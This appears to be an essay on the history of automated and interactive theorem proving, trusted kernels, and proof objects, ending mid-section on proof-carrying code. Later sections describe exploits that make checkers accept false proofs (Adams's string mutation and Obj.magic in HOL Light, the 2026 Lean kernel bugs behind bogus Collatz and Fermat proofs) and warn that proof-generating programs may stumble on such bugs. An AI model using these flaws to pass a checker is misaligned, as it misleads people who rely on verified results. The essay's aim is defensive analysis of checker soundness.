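Robin Milner met these difficulties at Swansea, where he joined a small group working on program verification in 1968. He wrote a resolution prover and, as he told Berger (2003) in an interview, "became shattered with the difficulty of doing anything interesting". He was using Robert Floyd's method, in which one states what should be true at various points in a program, then derives formulas whose truth would guarantee that the program is correct. Generating the formulas was easy enough, but Milner's prover could not prove them.

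Milner then borrowed a working Fortran program from a chemist. The chemist had packed several matrices into one large array to make the program faster, so a proof had to connect the matrices the chemist had in mind with positions in that array. People make this sort of connection all the time without thinking, and he realised how large a problem it would be for verification.

Milner always admired resolution, which he called "a wonderful breakthrough", but he objected that fully automatic provers could prove very little, and he still thought so in 2003. He said he had always been more interested in "amplifying human intelligence" than in artificial intelligence. Early in 1971 he moved to John McCarthy's artificial intelligence laboratory at Stanford, where he built a tool called Stanford LCF with Richard Weyhrauch and Malcolm Newey. *Tactics for mechanized reasoning* (Gordon, 2015) explains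 that the user stated a goal and gave commands that broke it into smaller goals. An induction command, for example, left the user to prove a base case and a step from each case to the next. A partly heuristic simplifier handled routine work. With the user directing the proof, Milner's group could work on proving a small compiler correct, which he found much easier than verifying a single ordinary program.

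Stanford LCF was a reaction to the weakness of automatic provers, though it still included some automation. It did not protect users from faulty code, since they had to trust that its commands broke goals up correctly. Milner addressed that problem later, in the successor he built at Edinburgh, whose programming language lets only the kernel create theorems.

The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn had taken the opposite approach in 1967. His Automath was a language for writing mathematics so exactly that any text that obeys its rules is also correct. In *Masterminds of Programming* (Biancuzzi and Chromatic, 2009), Milner describes the tools of 1970 as lying at two extremes. Resolution provers were "fully inventive", while Automath was "fully noninventive" and only checked the small steps that a person had written. In 1977 L. S. van Benthem Jutting completed an Automath version of Edmund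 Landau's textbook on the foundations of analysis, which constructs the real numbers from the whole numbers.

Automath is poor evidence that verification researchers distrusted automated provers, though it is sometimes cited for that. Someone translating Landau's textbook into Automath already has the proofs and doesn't need a program to find them. The translation shows that a patient person could get through a whole textbook using a checker that does no searching, which supports checking more than it discredits search.

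### "They are too weak for real problems"

People who preferred interactive tools had at least four different complaints about automated provers, and the evidence for weakness is the best. Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk, in *History of Interactive Theorem Proving*, judge that interactive proof is probably the only way to formalise most non-trivial theorems, "whether one likes it or not". This sounds more like resignation than distrust. (They were writing before AI models could formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, and even those models worked inside a proof assistant.)

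Automated provers did much better when the problem suited them. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP settled the Robbins problem, a question from the 1930s about whether three particular equations are enough to characterise Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The problem involves a few equations and almost no definitions, so a program could search through a huge number of consequences without using any other mathematics. Dean and Naibo classify the result as refined brute-force search, which seems fair, although mathematicians had failed to settle the question without it.

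Avigad (2019), in *Automated reasoning for the working mathematician*, makes a similar distinction. Automated reasoning copes with large, uniform problems in a restricted language but usually fails at open-ended ones. When he helped to formalise the central limit theorem in Isabelle, he sometimes called Sledgehammer, a tool that passes a goal to outside automated provers. It failed most of the time, but occasionally it found the one or two library facts he needed and saved him ten minutes of browsing. Others had more success. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, used Sledgehammer to move theories over from HOL Light without knowing much of the mathematics, and his file on Cauchy's integral theorem has 155 calls to the prover that reconstructs the proofs Sledgehammer finds.

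### "Nobody can follow what they produce"

A resolution proof splits its assumptions into clauses and derives a contradiction from them, so it rarely looks like anything a mathematician would write. Many researchers in the field did not mind. In *The automation of proof*, the sociologist MacKenzie (1995) distinguishes programs meant to imitate human deduction, programs whose builders considered resemblance to it irrelevant, and interactive tools that a person directs. Builders of the second kind could count an unreadable proof as a success. Others did care about readability, and in 1998 Ingo Dahn published a version of McCune's computer proof reworked for human readers.

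Users of proof assistants had the more practical worry that nobody could predict what the automation would do. Avigad spent 2009–10 with Georges Gonthier, who had formalised the four-colour theorem, and reports that Gonthier had "a deep mistrust of black-box automation". Heuristic procedures have no precise specification and their developers keep changing them, so a proof that relies on one may stop working after an update. Gonthier also feared that they would not scale to large projects. His team therefore spelled out its steps and used very little automation beyond a command that closed obvious goals. He was happy to let the kernel do long calculations, because those are deterministic.

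Avigad also wanted robust proofs, but for him that was a reason to use automation. He liked to write a list of intermediate claims and have Isabelle's `auto` tactic prove each one, because a proof that never names a library theorem still works when someone renames that theorem. He had also relied heavily on automation in his earlier proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out among large numbers. The proof's last file, about 4,000 lines long, calls Isabelle's simplifier 390 times and its arithmetic procedure 246 times.

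The two men disagreed about maintenance, which matters a great deal to anyone with a large library but doesn't affect whether its theorems are true. Neither worried that the automation would prove something false.

### "Their code is large and sometimes wrong"

The complaint about faulty code does bear on whether proved statements are true. The best evidence comes from Griffioen and Huisman, two Dutch researchers who had used an automated tool for years and grown tired of it. In 1998, in *A Comparison of PVS and Isabelle/HOL*, they set out to review the two provers the way consumer organisations review household products. The developers of PVS, at the research institute SRI in California, wanted a fast prover with a rich specification language for real engineering problems. Isabelle, from Cambridge and Munich, followed Milner's Edinburgh design.

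Both tools had a kernel, but PVS's developers had put powerful decision procedures inside theirs. A decision procedure is a program that settles every question of some limited kind, for example whether a set of inequalities between sums can all hold at once. Building these in made PVS quick and convenient, but it also made the kernel large and complicated. PVS had a public list of known bugs, and new ones turned up frequently. Most were only annoying, but some had recently allowed users to prove true = false. Griffioen and Huisman thought it reasonable to assume that more soundness bugs remained. SRI did not give out the source code, so users could not inspect or repair the kernel.

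Some of the marks they awarded are as follows:

| | PVS | Isabelle/HOL |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | − | ++ |
| Automation | + | + |
| Arithmetic decision procedures | ++ | +/− |
| Keeping track of an unfinished proof | ++ | +/− |
| User interface | ++ | + |
| Ease of getting started | + | − |

PVS and Isabelle received equal marks for automation. PVS could prove the formula for the sum of the first k whole numbers with one command. Isabelle also needed only one command to solve a well-known logic puzzle, which PVS could not do. They differed on soundness because of where their automation ran. Isabelle's procedures ran outside the kernel and had to prove each result through it, so their mistakes could not create false theorems. Griffioen and Huisman wanted their ideal tool to have PVS's decision procedures, written in this safer way.

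They still saw good reasons to use PVS. It missed fewer mistakes than many of their human colleagues did, and it could keep checking for longer. They knew of only one case of someone accidentally exploiting a soundness bug. Besides, people find most errors in a system while writing its specification, and PVS had an excellent specification language. I find the point about accidents convincing for an honest engineer who is trying to prove something true.

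It is much weaker for a program that generates thousands of proof attempts and keeps whatever passes, because such a program can hit on a bug by accident.

Isabelle had faults too. A new version in 1998 changed some of the automatic tactics, so Griffioen and Huisman had to adapt their old proofs, which is the kind of trouble Gonthier later wanted to avoid. Gordon, who built the HOL proof assistant, concedes that routing every step through a kernel usually makes an algorithm harder to program and that the results were sometimes slow, while PVS took less human effort. In 2015 he wrote that researchers had argued for at least 20 years about whether the extra assurance was worth the loss of speed, without settling the question.

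### "Users learn nothing from a failed search"

Somebody who stops the search about Bob after twenty rounds has two million clauses and can't tell why there is still no proof. The statement might be false, an assumption might be missing, or the proof might have been one round away. This uncertainty is a bigger problem in program verification than in mathematics, because programs usually contain mistakes when people first try to verify them. If a prover like Milner's fails to prove one of Floyd's formulas, the programmer needs to know whether to fix the program, strengthen the statements attached to it or let the prover run longer.

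The complaint is justified for provers that either finish or return nothing, but not all automation works that way. Avigad describes how his collaborator Johannes Hölzl would run `auto`, look at the goals it left unproved, and help it past the point where it got stuck. According to Paulson's *50 years of proof assistants* (2025), by about 2005 Isabelle also had tools that search for counterexamples, which a user can run before spending a day trying to prove something false.

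### The researchers who wanted automation

Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore began work on their prover in the early 1970s, before Edinburgh LCF existed, and they wanted it to find proofs by itself. It specialises in functions that call themselves and in proofs by induction. For example, it can prove without the user's help that joining lists a and b, then joining the result to c, gives the same list as joining a to the result of joining b and c. The definition of joining takes items off the front of the first list one at a time, so the prover tries induction on a. If a is empty, both sides are b followed by c. Otherwise both sides begin with the same item, and what remains is the same claim for a shorter list, which the prover can assume by induction.

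Harder theorems require considerable help from the user, who reads the prover's printed account of its attempt to see where it got stuck, then proposes a lemma that might help. Once the prover has proved the lemma, it can use it automatically in later proofs. Boyer and Moore's tool therefore works automatically on each lemma, while a person plans the overall proof. The complaints about unreadable output and uninformative failure largely don't apply to it.

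ACL2, the current member of this family, can automatically prove theorems that take many manual steps in tactic-based tools, as Gordon himself says. He adds that when somebody programmed Boyer and Moore's main heuristics as a tactic in HOL, the result was less general and slower than ACL2. Coglio and Swords (2023), in *Preface*, call ACL2 "industrial-strength", and the Association for Computing Machinery gave the family its Software System Award for 2005.

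Model checking went further in removing the user from the proof. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and, independently, Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France invented it in the early 1980s. A model checker explores every state that a design can reach and tests a property in each one, such as that two processors never both have permission to change the same piece of memory. If the check fails, the engineer gets a list of the steps that lead to the bad state. In 1992 Clarke's group used the method to find errors in a published standard for keeping processors' copies of memory consistent. The main limitation is size, since a circuit with 100 one-bit storage cells may have 2^100 states.

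PVS belongs on this side too. Researchers had already applied it to fault-tolerant flight control and Space Shuttle requirements when Griffioen and Huisman reviewed it.

Milner's successors also pursued automation. Gordon spent a week at SRI in July 1995 to learn about PVS, and in *Notes on PVS from a HOL perspective* he discussed what PVS implied for HOL's future. Paulson remembers the following years as "something of an arms race in automation". He built a search procedure and teased HOL users with it on their mailing list, until John Harrison wrote a better one for HOL Light. Tobias Nipkow improved Isabelle's simplifier with ideas from Boyer and Moore's prover.

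### Different customers, different proofs

Donald MacKenzie's book *Mechanizing Proof* (2001) is the main history of these disagreements. MacKenzie and his colleagues interviewed people on most sides, including Milner, Moore, Dijkstra and DeMillo, according to a review by Groce. In a later talk, MacKenzie (2003) described "cultures of proving" that differ from those of ordinary mathematics, and mentioned an automated prover whose construction reflected national security priorities. By looking at who paid for proofs, he explains much that technical arguments leave out.

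Security agencies paid for much of the early American work. An attacker would look for the one case that testers had missed, so the agencies wanted a proof that no program could get round the rules on who may read classified data. But proofs about code were slow. Trained specialists using Gypsy, one of the leading tools, verified perhaps two to six lines a day. The US Department of Defense's 1985 standard therefore required only a proof about the system's design, made with an approved tool, even for its highest rating. Boyer and Moore, who were among the keenest builders of automatic provers, evidently wanted a stricter standard. They called the requirement a travesty of mathematical proof, because the running program might not follow the design. Peter Neumann of SRI defended it, arguing that proofs about code are irrelevant if the specification is wrong.

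Chip makers worried about money and deadlines. In 1994 a fault in the division circuitry of Intel's Pentium processor led to a recall that cost nearly half a billion dollars. Manufacturers want to find errors before production begins, so a quick counterexample may be more useful to them than an elegant proof. Model checking suited this need well. For arithmetic circuits, though, companies also used theorem provers, and Science (2005) reported that AMD used ACL2 while Intel used HOL Light. The two competitors had much the same problem but chose tools from opposite traditions, so customers' needs cannot fully explain their choices. The people each company happened to hire probably mattered too.

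Few mathematicians used interactive provers until recently. As late as about 2016, Avigad would complain that they could be counted on one hand. They had no deadlines to meet and no attackers to defend against. They wanted to state ordinary mathematics in full generality and build on the results for decades, so an expressive language and a carefully maintained library mattered more to them than fast proof search.

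### How skeptical was the community?

In *Programming Proof*, the historian Dick (2015) finds that the early researchers agreed that computers could contribute something new to mathematics but disagreed about almost everything else, including what should count as a proof.

Milner and others who built interactive tools in the 1970s doubted that automated provers were strong enough to be useful on their own. In the 1990s, the users and builders of LCF-style tools objected to large provers whose answers nobody could check. But verification researchers as a group did not distrust automation. The inventors of model checking, the developers of PVS, and Boyer and Moore were all exceptions, and Paulson and Gordon wanted as much automation as they could get without having to trust its results unchecked.

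In 2019, Avigad still found the automated and interactive communities "largely segregated." He recalls that he was tired of interactive proving and hoped to learn more about automation when Leonardo de Moura, already well known for the SMT solver Z3, began work on Lean. De Moura persuaded him that even someone who mainly cares about automation should build it on a secure logical foundation, both to make it reliable and so that people can tell what its results mean.

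## How does a small kernel make an untrusted prover safe to use?

Proof assistants keep the programs that search for proofs out of the trusted computing base in two ways. In the LCF approach, which Robin Milner's group developed at Edinburgh, a kernel checks each step as the prover takes it, and the system then discards the step. In the design named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, the system writes out the whole proof so that a separate program can check it again.

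### "Theorem" as a protected type

Milner's first proof assistant, Stanford LCF, kept its proofs in memory. Paulson (2022) recalls in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that the laboratory's computer could address little more than a megabyte, which dozens of researchers shared and proofs easily filled. For Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep the theorems and throw away the proof steps. Michael Gordon, whom Paulson quotes, compared this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the earlier parts of a proof to make room for the later ones.

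If a prover doesn't keep the steps of its proofs, something else has to guarantee that every theorem was proved. Milner used the type system of ML, a programming language he designed for this purpose. An ML programmer can define an abstract type. Other code can store values of that type and pass them around, but can create them only by calling a short list of approved functions. In Edinburgh LCF, `thm` (for "theorem") is an abstract type, and the approved functions are the axioms and inference rules of the logic. The compiler rejects any code that creates a `thm` another way. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison compares this to an operating system, where only the kernel may use the processor's privileged mode.

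### A kernel with three rules

Here is a complete LCF kernel for a very small logic, whose only connective is "implies". It is written in OCaml, a descendant of ML:

```
type formula = Atom of string | Implies of formula * formula

module Kernel : sig
  type thm
  val assume    : formula -> thm
  val mp        : thm -> thm -> thm
  val discharge : formula -> thm -> thm
  val read      : thm -> formula list * formula
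end = struct
  type thm = Thm of formula list * formula
  let assume p = Thm ([p], p)
  let mp (Thm (a, f)) (Thm (b, p)) =
    match f with
    | Implies (p', q) when p' = p -> Thm (a @ b, q)
    | _ -> failwith "mp: these theorems do not fit together"
  let discharge p (Thm (a, q)) =
    Thm (List.filter (fun h -> h <> p) a, Implies (p, q))
  let read (Thm (a, p)) = (a, p)
end
```

A theorem here is a list of assumptions and a conclusion. Logicians put the symbol ⊢ between them, so `p, q ⊢ r` means that r follows from p and q. The part between `sig` and `end` lists everything the rest of the program can use. It includes the type `thm` but not `Thm`, the constructor that builds theorems, so only code inside the kernel can use `Thm`.

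The kernel has three rules. `assume p` produces `p ⊢ p`, since p follows from itself. `mp` is short for modus ponens. It takes a theorem that concludes p → q and another that concludes p, and returns q under the assumptions of both. `discharge p` takes a theorem that concludes q, removes p from its assumptions if p is among them, and concludes p → q instead. (`read` lets other code look at a theorem but cannot create one.)

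With these rules one can prove that implications chain together, meaning that if p implies q and q implies r, then p implies r:

| Step | Call | Resulting theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `assume` (p → q) | p → q ⊢ p → q |
| 2 | `assume` p | p ⊢ p |
| 3 | `mp` on steps 1 and 2 | p → q, p ⊢ q |
| 4 | `assume` (q → r) | q → r ⊢ q → r |
| 5 | `mp` on steps 4 and 3 | q → r, p → q, p ⊢ r |
| 6 | `discharge` p | q → r, p → q ⊢ p → r |
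| 7 | `discharge` (q → r) | p → q ⊢ (q → r) → (p → r) |
| 8 | `discharge` (p → q) | ⊢ (p → q) → ((q → r) → (p → r)) |

The last theorem has no assumptions left, so it holds for any p, q and r.

Checking the three rules is enough to trust every theorem this kernel will produce. A theorem counts as correct if its conclusion is true whenever all its assumptions are. `assume` always produces a correct theorem, and the other two rules produce correct theorems from correct ones. Any sequence of calls, however long, therefore ends in a correct theorem, no matter who or what chose the calls.

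### What a faulty tactic can do

Suppose a programmer writes a tactic to derive p from p → q and q, which is a classic fallacy. The tactic has to call `mp`, which compares the p in p → q with the q it was given and stops with an error because they differ. The programmer might try to bypass the rules by writing `Thm ([], Atom "p")`, but `Thm` is undefined outside the kernel, so the program will not compile.

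Many tactics work backwards from a goal. In Edinburgh LCF, such a tactic returns a list of smaller goals and a function that builds the original theorem from theorems for those goals. A faulty tactic might reduce the goal r to q when nobody has shown that q implies r. The user could then waste time proving q, because the function would fail to build r. In Stanford LCF, the same fault could have produced a false theorem.

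A faulty tactic can also run forever or prove something other than the goal. For example, when asked to prove r, it could call `assume r`, which returns the theorem `r ⊢ r`. This theorem is correct but useless, and a user who looks only at its conclusion might think the tactic had proved r. A person or program still has to check that the whole theorem, including its assumptions, matches the intended one.

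### Proofs written out for another program

The toy kernel could instead keep a record of the calls. The eight steps above fit into a single expression, and Lean's proof object for the same theorem is even shorter:

```
fun (f : p → q) (g : q → r) (h : p) => g (f h)
```

Each `fun` variable introduces an assumption. Applying a function corresponds to `mp`, and binding a variable with `fun` corresponds to `discharge`. Anyone who knows the rules can write a program that checks what this line proves, without using the software that found the proof.

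Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk named this possibility the de Bruijn criterion. By their definition, which Paulson quotes, a proof assistant meets the criterion if a small program can independently check its proofs. The proof may take up megabytes, but the checker only has to confirm that each step obeys one of a few rules. A skeptic can write their own checker and then needs to trust only that program, what it runs on and the logic.

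Lean and LCF systems use types for different purposes. Lean's kernel checks a proof by checking its type. In an LCF system, all theorems have the same type, `thm`. ML's type checker stops code outside the kernel from creating theorems directly, but it doesn't check their logic.

An LCF system can also write out its proofs, because every step passes through the kernel, which can record it. Harrison calls this a straightforward change, and says that an LCF prover in a sense already meets the de Bruijn criterion, except that each piece of the proof exists only for a moment. *Memories* (Paulson, 2022) credits the computer scientist Talia Ringer with a good name for these pieces, "ephemeral proof objects". Paulson prefers to call the LCF approach an alternative to the de Bruijn criterion, because by default the user gets no record to check. His distinction seems more useful to a skeptic who wants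 to check the result on another machine.

### Memory, and trust in the programming language

Proof objects can be very large. Adams reports in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* that the main text alone of the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 1.3 billion basic inference steps in HOL Light. Even at ten bytes a step, a full record would fill 13 gigabytes, but an LCF kernel can perform the steps without storing them. Paulson writes that it is still not difficult to run out of memory, because proofs have grown as fast as computers have.

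Rechecking Lean's library, Mathlib, takes only modest computing resources, though. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* reports that the official kernel takes 33.7 minutes and 9.9 gigabytes of memory. The independent checker nanoda, using four threads, takes 16 minutes and 5.9 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can manage.

The LCF approach avoids this drawback but depends on the programming language to protect the kernel. OCaml, in which HOL Light is written, did not protect it completely. Adams shows how to prove a falsehood in HOL Light without leaving a trace. HOL Light stores the name of its constant T ("true") as a string, and OCaml at the time let programs change a string's letters after creating it. Adams's code takes the theorem that T holds, changes the stored letter to F, uses an ordinary inference rule to obtain the theorem that F ("false") holds, and changes the letter back.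 OCaml also has an undocumented function, `Obj.magic`, which lets a user turn anything into a theorem by making the compiler treat a value as if it had another type.

Nobody is likely to do this by accident, but Adams argues that someone who audits a proof should not assume good intentions. In his paper, he altered a fragment of the Kepler proof so that it proved a false formula, and challenged readers to work out how. Isabelle's dialect of ML lacks both loopholes, so it is fairer to blame OCaml than the LCF approach. Still, users of an LCF system have to trust the language as well as the kernel.

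In the de Bruijn design, the checker can run as a separate program, out of reach of the code that produced the proof. This helped in July 2026, when Patrick Hulin used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to find a soundness bug in Lean's kernel. According to Lean's release notes (Lean, 2026), a malicious program could exploit the bug only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Users who checked suspicious proofs with comparator, the recommended tool, were safe. But isolation protects only the checking itself. The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published exploited a fault in a string-slicing function outside Lean's kernel.

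### Why some kernels grow

HOL Light's kernel is small because its logic starts with very little. It has ten inference rules, and "equals" is essentially the only built-in logical constant. Even "and" is a definition:

p ∧ q means (λf. f p q) = (λf. f ⊤ ⊤)

Here λf introduces a function of f, and ⊤ stands for "true". The equation means that giving p and q to any function f produces the same result as giving it "true" twice, which holds only if p and q are both true. HOL Light defines the other connectives in a similar way and derives their usual rules from the ten basic rules. It then adds three mathematical axioms, one of which asserts that an infinite collection exists, and users build the numbers from there. A mistake in this construction might make a definition useless, but it cannot introduce a contradiction.

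Rocq and Lean start with more. In both, users can declare an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. The natural numbers, for example, consist of zero and the successor of any natural number. From such a declaration Lean's kernel produces the matching principle of induction. It also has to make sure that the declaration is harmless, as this one is not:

```
inductive Bad where
  | mk : (Bad → False) → Bad
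```

In this declaration, `mk` builds a member of `Bad` from a proof that `Bad` has no members. Any member b therefore contains a function that turns members of `Bad` into proofs of `False`, and applying it to b proves `False`. So `Bad` has no members. But `mk` can use this proof to build a member, which is a contradiction. Lean's kernel rejects the declaration because `Bad` appears to the left of an arrow in its own definition. If a bug in that test let the declaration through, every statement would be provable in Lean.

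More convenient declarations need more complicated tests. For example, a type of tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees is a "nested" inductive type, because its definition uses the tree type inside another type, the list. Lean 3 translated nested types into simpler ones before they reached the kernel. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) explains that this was slow and did not work for every declaration, so the developers of Lean 4 moved the translation into the kernel. In July 2026, that part of the kernel turned out to contain the bug that had allowed a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

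The other main reason kernels grow is the need to calculate quickly. HOL Light has no built-in rule for computing, so it must prove that 5 + 9 + 1 = 15 through a long series of logical steps. *Fast Evaluation in HOL* (Myreen, 2024) describes how adding a computing function to the kernel of Candle, a relative of HOL Light, made some calculations several orders of magnitude faster. Lean's logic defines a natural number as zero with "successor" applied to it repeatedly, so writing a million this way would take a million symbols. Lean 4's kernel instead stores numbers in the usual compact form and multiplies them with ordinary machine arithmetic. Rocq's kernel includes a virtual machine for running programs quickly, and one option uses the entire OCaml compiler. Proofs such as Gonthier's of the four-colour theorem need this speed.

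Published line counts show the difference, though people have drawn the boundary of the kernel in different places:

| System | What the count covers | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | kernel, according to Harrison | about 400 |
| HOL Light | logical core, according to Adams | 900 |
| nanoda | independent checker for Lean | under 5,000 |
| Rocq (2016) | logical core, according to Adams | about 13,100 |
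| Lean | official kernel, a rough estimate from 2025 | about 20,000 |
| Rocq (2021) | kernel with its virtual machine | about 30,000 |

The estimate for Lean comes from the mathematician Floris van Doorn, in a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025). He warned that he was no great authority and added that nobody had tried to make the kernel as small as possible. The 2021 figure for Rocq comes from *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021), which puts "small" in quotation marks when describing the kernel.

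Nanoda checks proofs in the same logic as Lean's official kernel with about a quarter of the code, so the richness of that logic explains only part of the official kernel's size. But nanoda is several times as long as HOL Light's kernel, and that difference is harder to remove.

### The dispute of 2026

Paulson has objected to proof objects for years. In *Why don't you use dependent types?* (Paulson, 2025), he called them "completely unnecessary and a huge waste of space". He returned to the subject on 30 July 2026 in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), days after the bogus Collatz disproof had passed both Lean's kernel and an outdated version of nanoda. There he calls proof objects dead weight and compares them to a spare car that you tow everywhere in case yours breaks down, only to find when it does that the spare doesn't work either. He also says he knows of no case in which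 an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

Paulson also complains that Lean and Rocq build recursive functions and data types into the kernel, where a mistake can make the logic inconsistent. Isabelle's developers constructed them from the basic axioms, which was laborious but avoided that risk. He borrows Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what we want has the advantages of theft over honest toil. He concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone who cares about soundness above all.

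On 1 August, de Moura (2026) in effect replied with *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. He sees the ability to recheck proofs separately as a main protection, as he had already argued in March. He points out that the Collatz disproof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each checker, and that the developers of nanoda had already fixed theirs. Some people had suggested restricting the programs that Lean users can write to generate proofs, but de Moura calls this misguided because an attacker could write the compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. A kernel has to reject bad input on its own, in its own process, and proof objects make that possible.

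His report also contains an answer to Paulson's remark about independent checkers. After the Collatz affair, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in security to look for more programming mistakes in Lean's kernel. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them. Paulson's remark described what he knew on 30 July and was out of date within two days. However, these mistakes were found by a deliberate search, not because nanoda rejected a false theorem that somebody had believed. De Moura's report therefore shows that a second checker can catch kernel errors, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

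A second checker adds less protection against deliberate attacks than against random bugs. The same false proof would rarely get past both checkers by chance, but somebody who wants one accepted can look for a bug in each and exploit both in a single proof. AI models make that search easier. Nanoda has also had serious bugs. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, it once accepted a proof of `False` because it compared levels of Lean's hierarchy of types incorrectly, in effect accepting that 1 ≤ 0.

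It also matters how independent the checkers are. The Lean Kernel Arena now tests dozens of them, written in languages including Rust, Java and COBOL. But one of the best known, lean4lean, follows the official kernel's code so closely that the Arena describes it as "not really an independent implementation", and it had the same Collatz bug. Agreement between lean4lean and the official kernel is therefore weaker evidence that a proof is correct than agreement between either of them and nanoda.

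Paulson's point about large kernels is better supported. Carneiro reports that nobody found a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel throughout its release history, while Lean 4's kernel acquired some after developers extended it for speed. But both versions have proof objects, so proof objects cannot explain the difference. HOL Light's kernel has also stayed tiny, even though the system can export its proofs for Isabelle to check. The choice of what goes into a kernel is largely separate from the choice of whether the system writes out its proofs, and Paulson's comparison with the spare car treats them as one.

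Moving Lean's inductive types out of the kernel would not be easy, and Paulson says he isn't sure why such logics seem to need them there. He is more confident that mathematicians can do without such logics. His group used Isabelle's simpler logic to formalise Grothendieck's schemes, a famously abstract part of modern geometry, after colleagues doubted it was adequate for serious mathematics. According to Paulson, the critics then stopped saying that such mathematics was impossible in his logic and started saying that proofs were nicer in theirs. Still, most mathematicians who use proof assistants have chosen Lean. They are unlikely to give up its library for a smaller kernel, but they can already use a second checker.

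When a program generates proofs in bulk, it may run a lot of strange code in the same process as the kernel. Checking the finished proofs in a separate process, and preferably with a second checker as well, is worth 16 minutes and a few gigabytes.

### Proving the kernel correct

A kernel small enough to read may also be small enough to verify. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes this difficult, because a consistent logic capable of modest arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. (An inconsistent logic can, because it can prove anything, so such a proof would not be reassuring anyway.) Proving a proof assistant's logic consistent therefore requires assuming something that the logic itself cannot prove.

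Harrison used HOL Light to verify a model of its own kernel, and came close to proving the logic's consistency within that logic in two ways. He proved that a slightly weaker logic is consistent, and he used a slightly stronger logic to prove that the full one is. In both proofs he interpreted every type as a set and showed that each of the ten rules derives only true statements from true statements.

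For the weaker logic, Harrison dropped the axiom of infinity, which says that an infinite set exists. The basic types can then be finite sets. The type of truth values has two members, and the type of individuals can have just one. The functions from one finite set to another also form a finite set, so every type in the weaker logic is finite, and ordinary HOL can describe them all at once. With the axiom of infinity restored, the types include an infinite set, the larger set of all its subsets, the still larger set of all subsets of that, and so on. HOL cannot prove that any set is big enough to contain all of these, so Harrison added an axiom saying that one exists. Standard set theory proves this axiom, so few mathematicians would object to it.

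Both results cover the errors that worried Harrison in practice, though neither is quite the one Gödel rules out. Almost all the bugs in implementations of HOL had involved renaming variables. For example, a function might take a true-or-false value called x and return something else, also called x, whose type is still open. If a user sets that type to true-or-false, the two x's look identical, and code that fails to rename one of them turns the function into one that returns its own input. A kernel with this bug can prove a contradiction even without the axiom of infinity, so the proof for the weaker logic would have exposed it.

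A bug in HOL Light could in principle have let it accept an invalid proof of its own correctness. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would affect this one proof. His better answer relied on proof objects, even though HOL Light is an LCF system. HOL Light can write out its proofs, and Steven Obua had made it possible to check them in Isabelle, which works quite differently inside.

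Harrison's model left out definitions and simplified the behaviour of OCaml, so it did not cover the changeable text that Adams exploited. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added the rules for definitions and produced a verified kernel in CakeML, a version of ML with a precise mathematical definition. They also separated soundness from consistency. The rules are sound if everything they derive is true in every model of the axioms. HOL can prove this about itself because the statement does not require a model to exist. Gödel's theorem only prevents HOL from proving that a model exists.

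Candle extends this work to a whole proof assistant. Freek Wiedijk prompted it in 2011, when he heard a conference talk about verifying the software beneath another prover and asked whether the speakers could do the same for HOL Light. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, Candle is a clone of HOL Light with a correctness proof that covers the machine code the processor runs. The proof establishes that every theorem Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic. When its developers added the fast computing function to the kernel, they extended the proof to cover it, so Candle became faster without relying on unverified kernel code. Users still have to trust the hardware and HOL4, the proof assistant that checked the correctness proof.

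The job is much harder for Rocq. The MetaRocq project (formerly MetaCoq) has built a type checker for most of Rocq's logic, though it leaves out some features, including the module system. In *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq*, Sozeau, Forster and colleagues (2024) prove that the checker accepts exactly what their specification allows. This is useful because Rocq has had about one critical bug a year, mostly from programming errors rather than flaws in the theory. The proof assumes that the specified logic is sound, as Gödel's theorem leads one to expect. Sozeau and colleagues describe this as replacing a trusted code base with a trusted theory base. The work also uncovered a case where Rocq's official checker rejected something it should have accepted, and the developers fixed it.

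Carneiro began a similar project for Lean with lean4lean, a checker written in Lean so that people can prove things about it in Lean. He first made it complete enough to check all of Mathlib, which it does in about a third more time than the official kernel, and left most of the proofs for later. While formalising the theory, he found an error in his earlier pen-and-paper work on Lean's logic. The error affected his proof that an expression has essentially only one type, so that claim became a conjecture again. His argument for the logic's consistency still held because it did not need the claim. Lean's rules can also send a checker into an endless calculation, so lean4lean stops after 1,000 nested calls of certain kinds, a limit high enough for everything in Mathlib.

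By August 2026 the consistency proof in lean4lean still did not cover inductive types, which is where the Collatz bug was. De Moura says anyone who tried to finish that part would have found the bug. This is plausible, since the proof could not have succeeded, but until somebody finishes such a proof, the unverified part can contain the same mistakes as any other program. Con-leche, the kernel Claude wrote, has a consistency proof. In the Arena's test it rechecks Mathlib in 17 minutes, about half the official kernel's time, so such a proof need not make a kernel slow. Gödel's limit applies to con-leche too, so a proof that all of Lean's logic is consistent has to assume something Lean cannot prove.

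## How did automatic solvers come to be accepted?

SAT and SMT solvers are large programs tuned for speed, and most run outside any proof assistant. Few developers would accept the delay of sending every step through a kernel. Researchers found they could still use an untrusted solver safely by requiring it to output a certificate, which is evidence that a simpler program can use to check the solver's answer.

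### Evidence from a stranger

Suppose an operating system lets applications install small filters that pick out the network packets they want. A filter runs fastest inside the operating system itself, but a faulty or malicious one could read other programs' memory there. In 1997 Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, proposed that whoever supplies such code should also supply a proof that it is safe:

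1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, which lists what foreign code may do.
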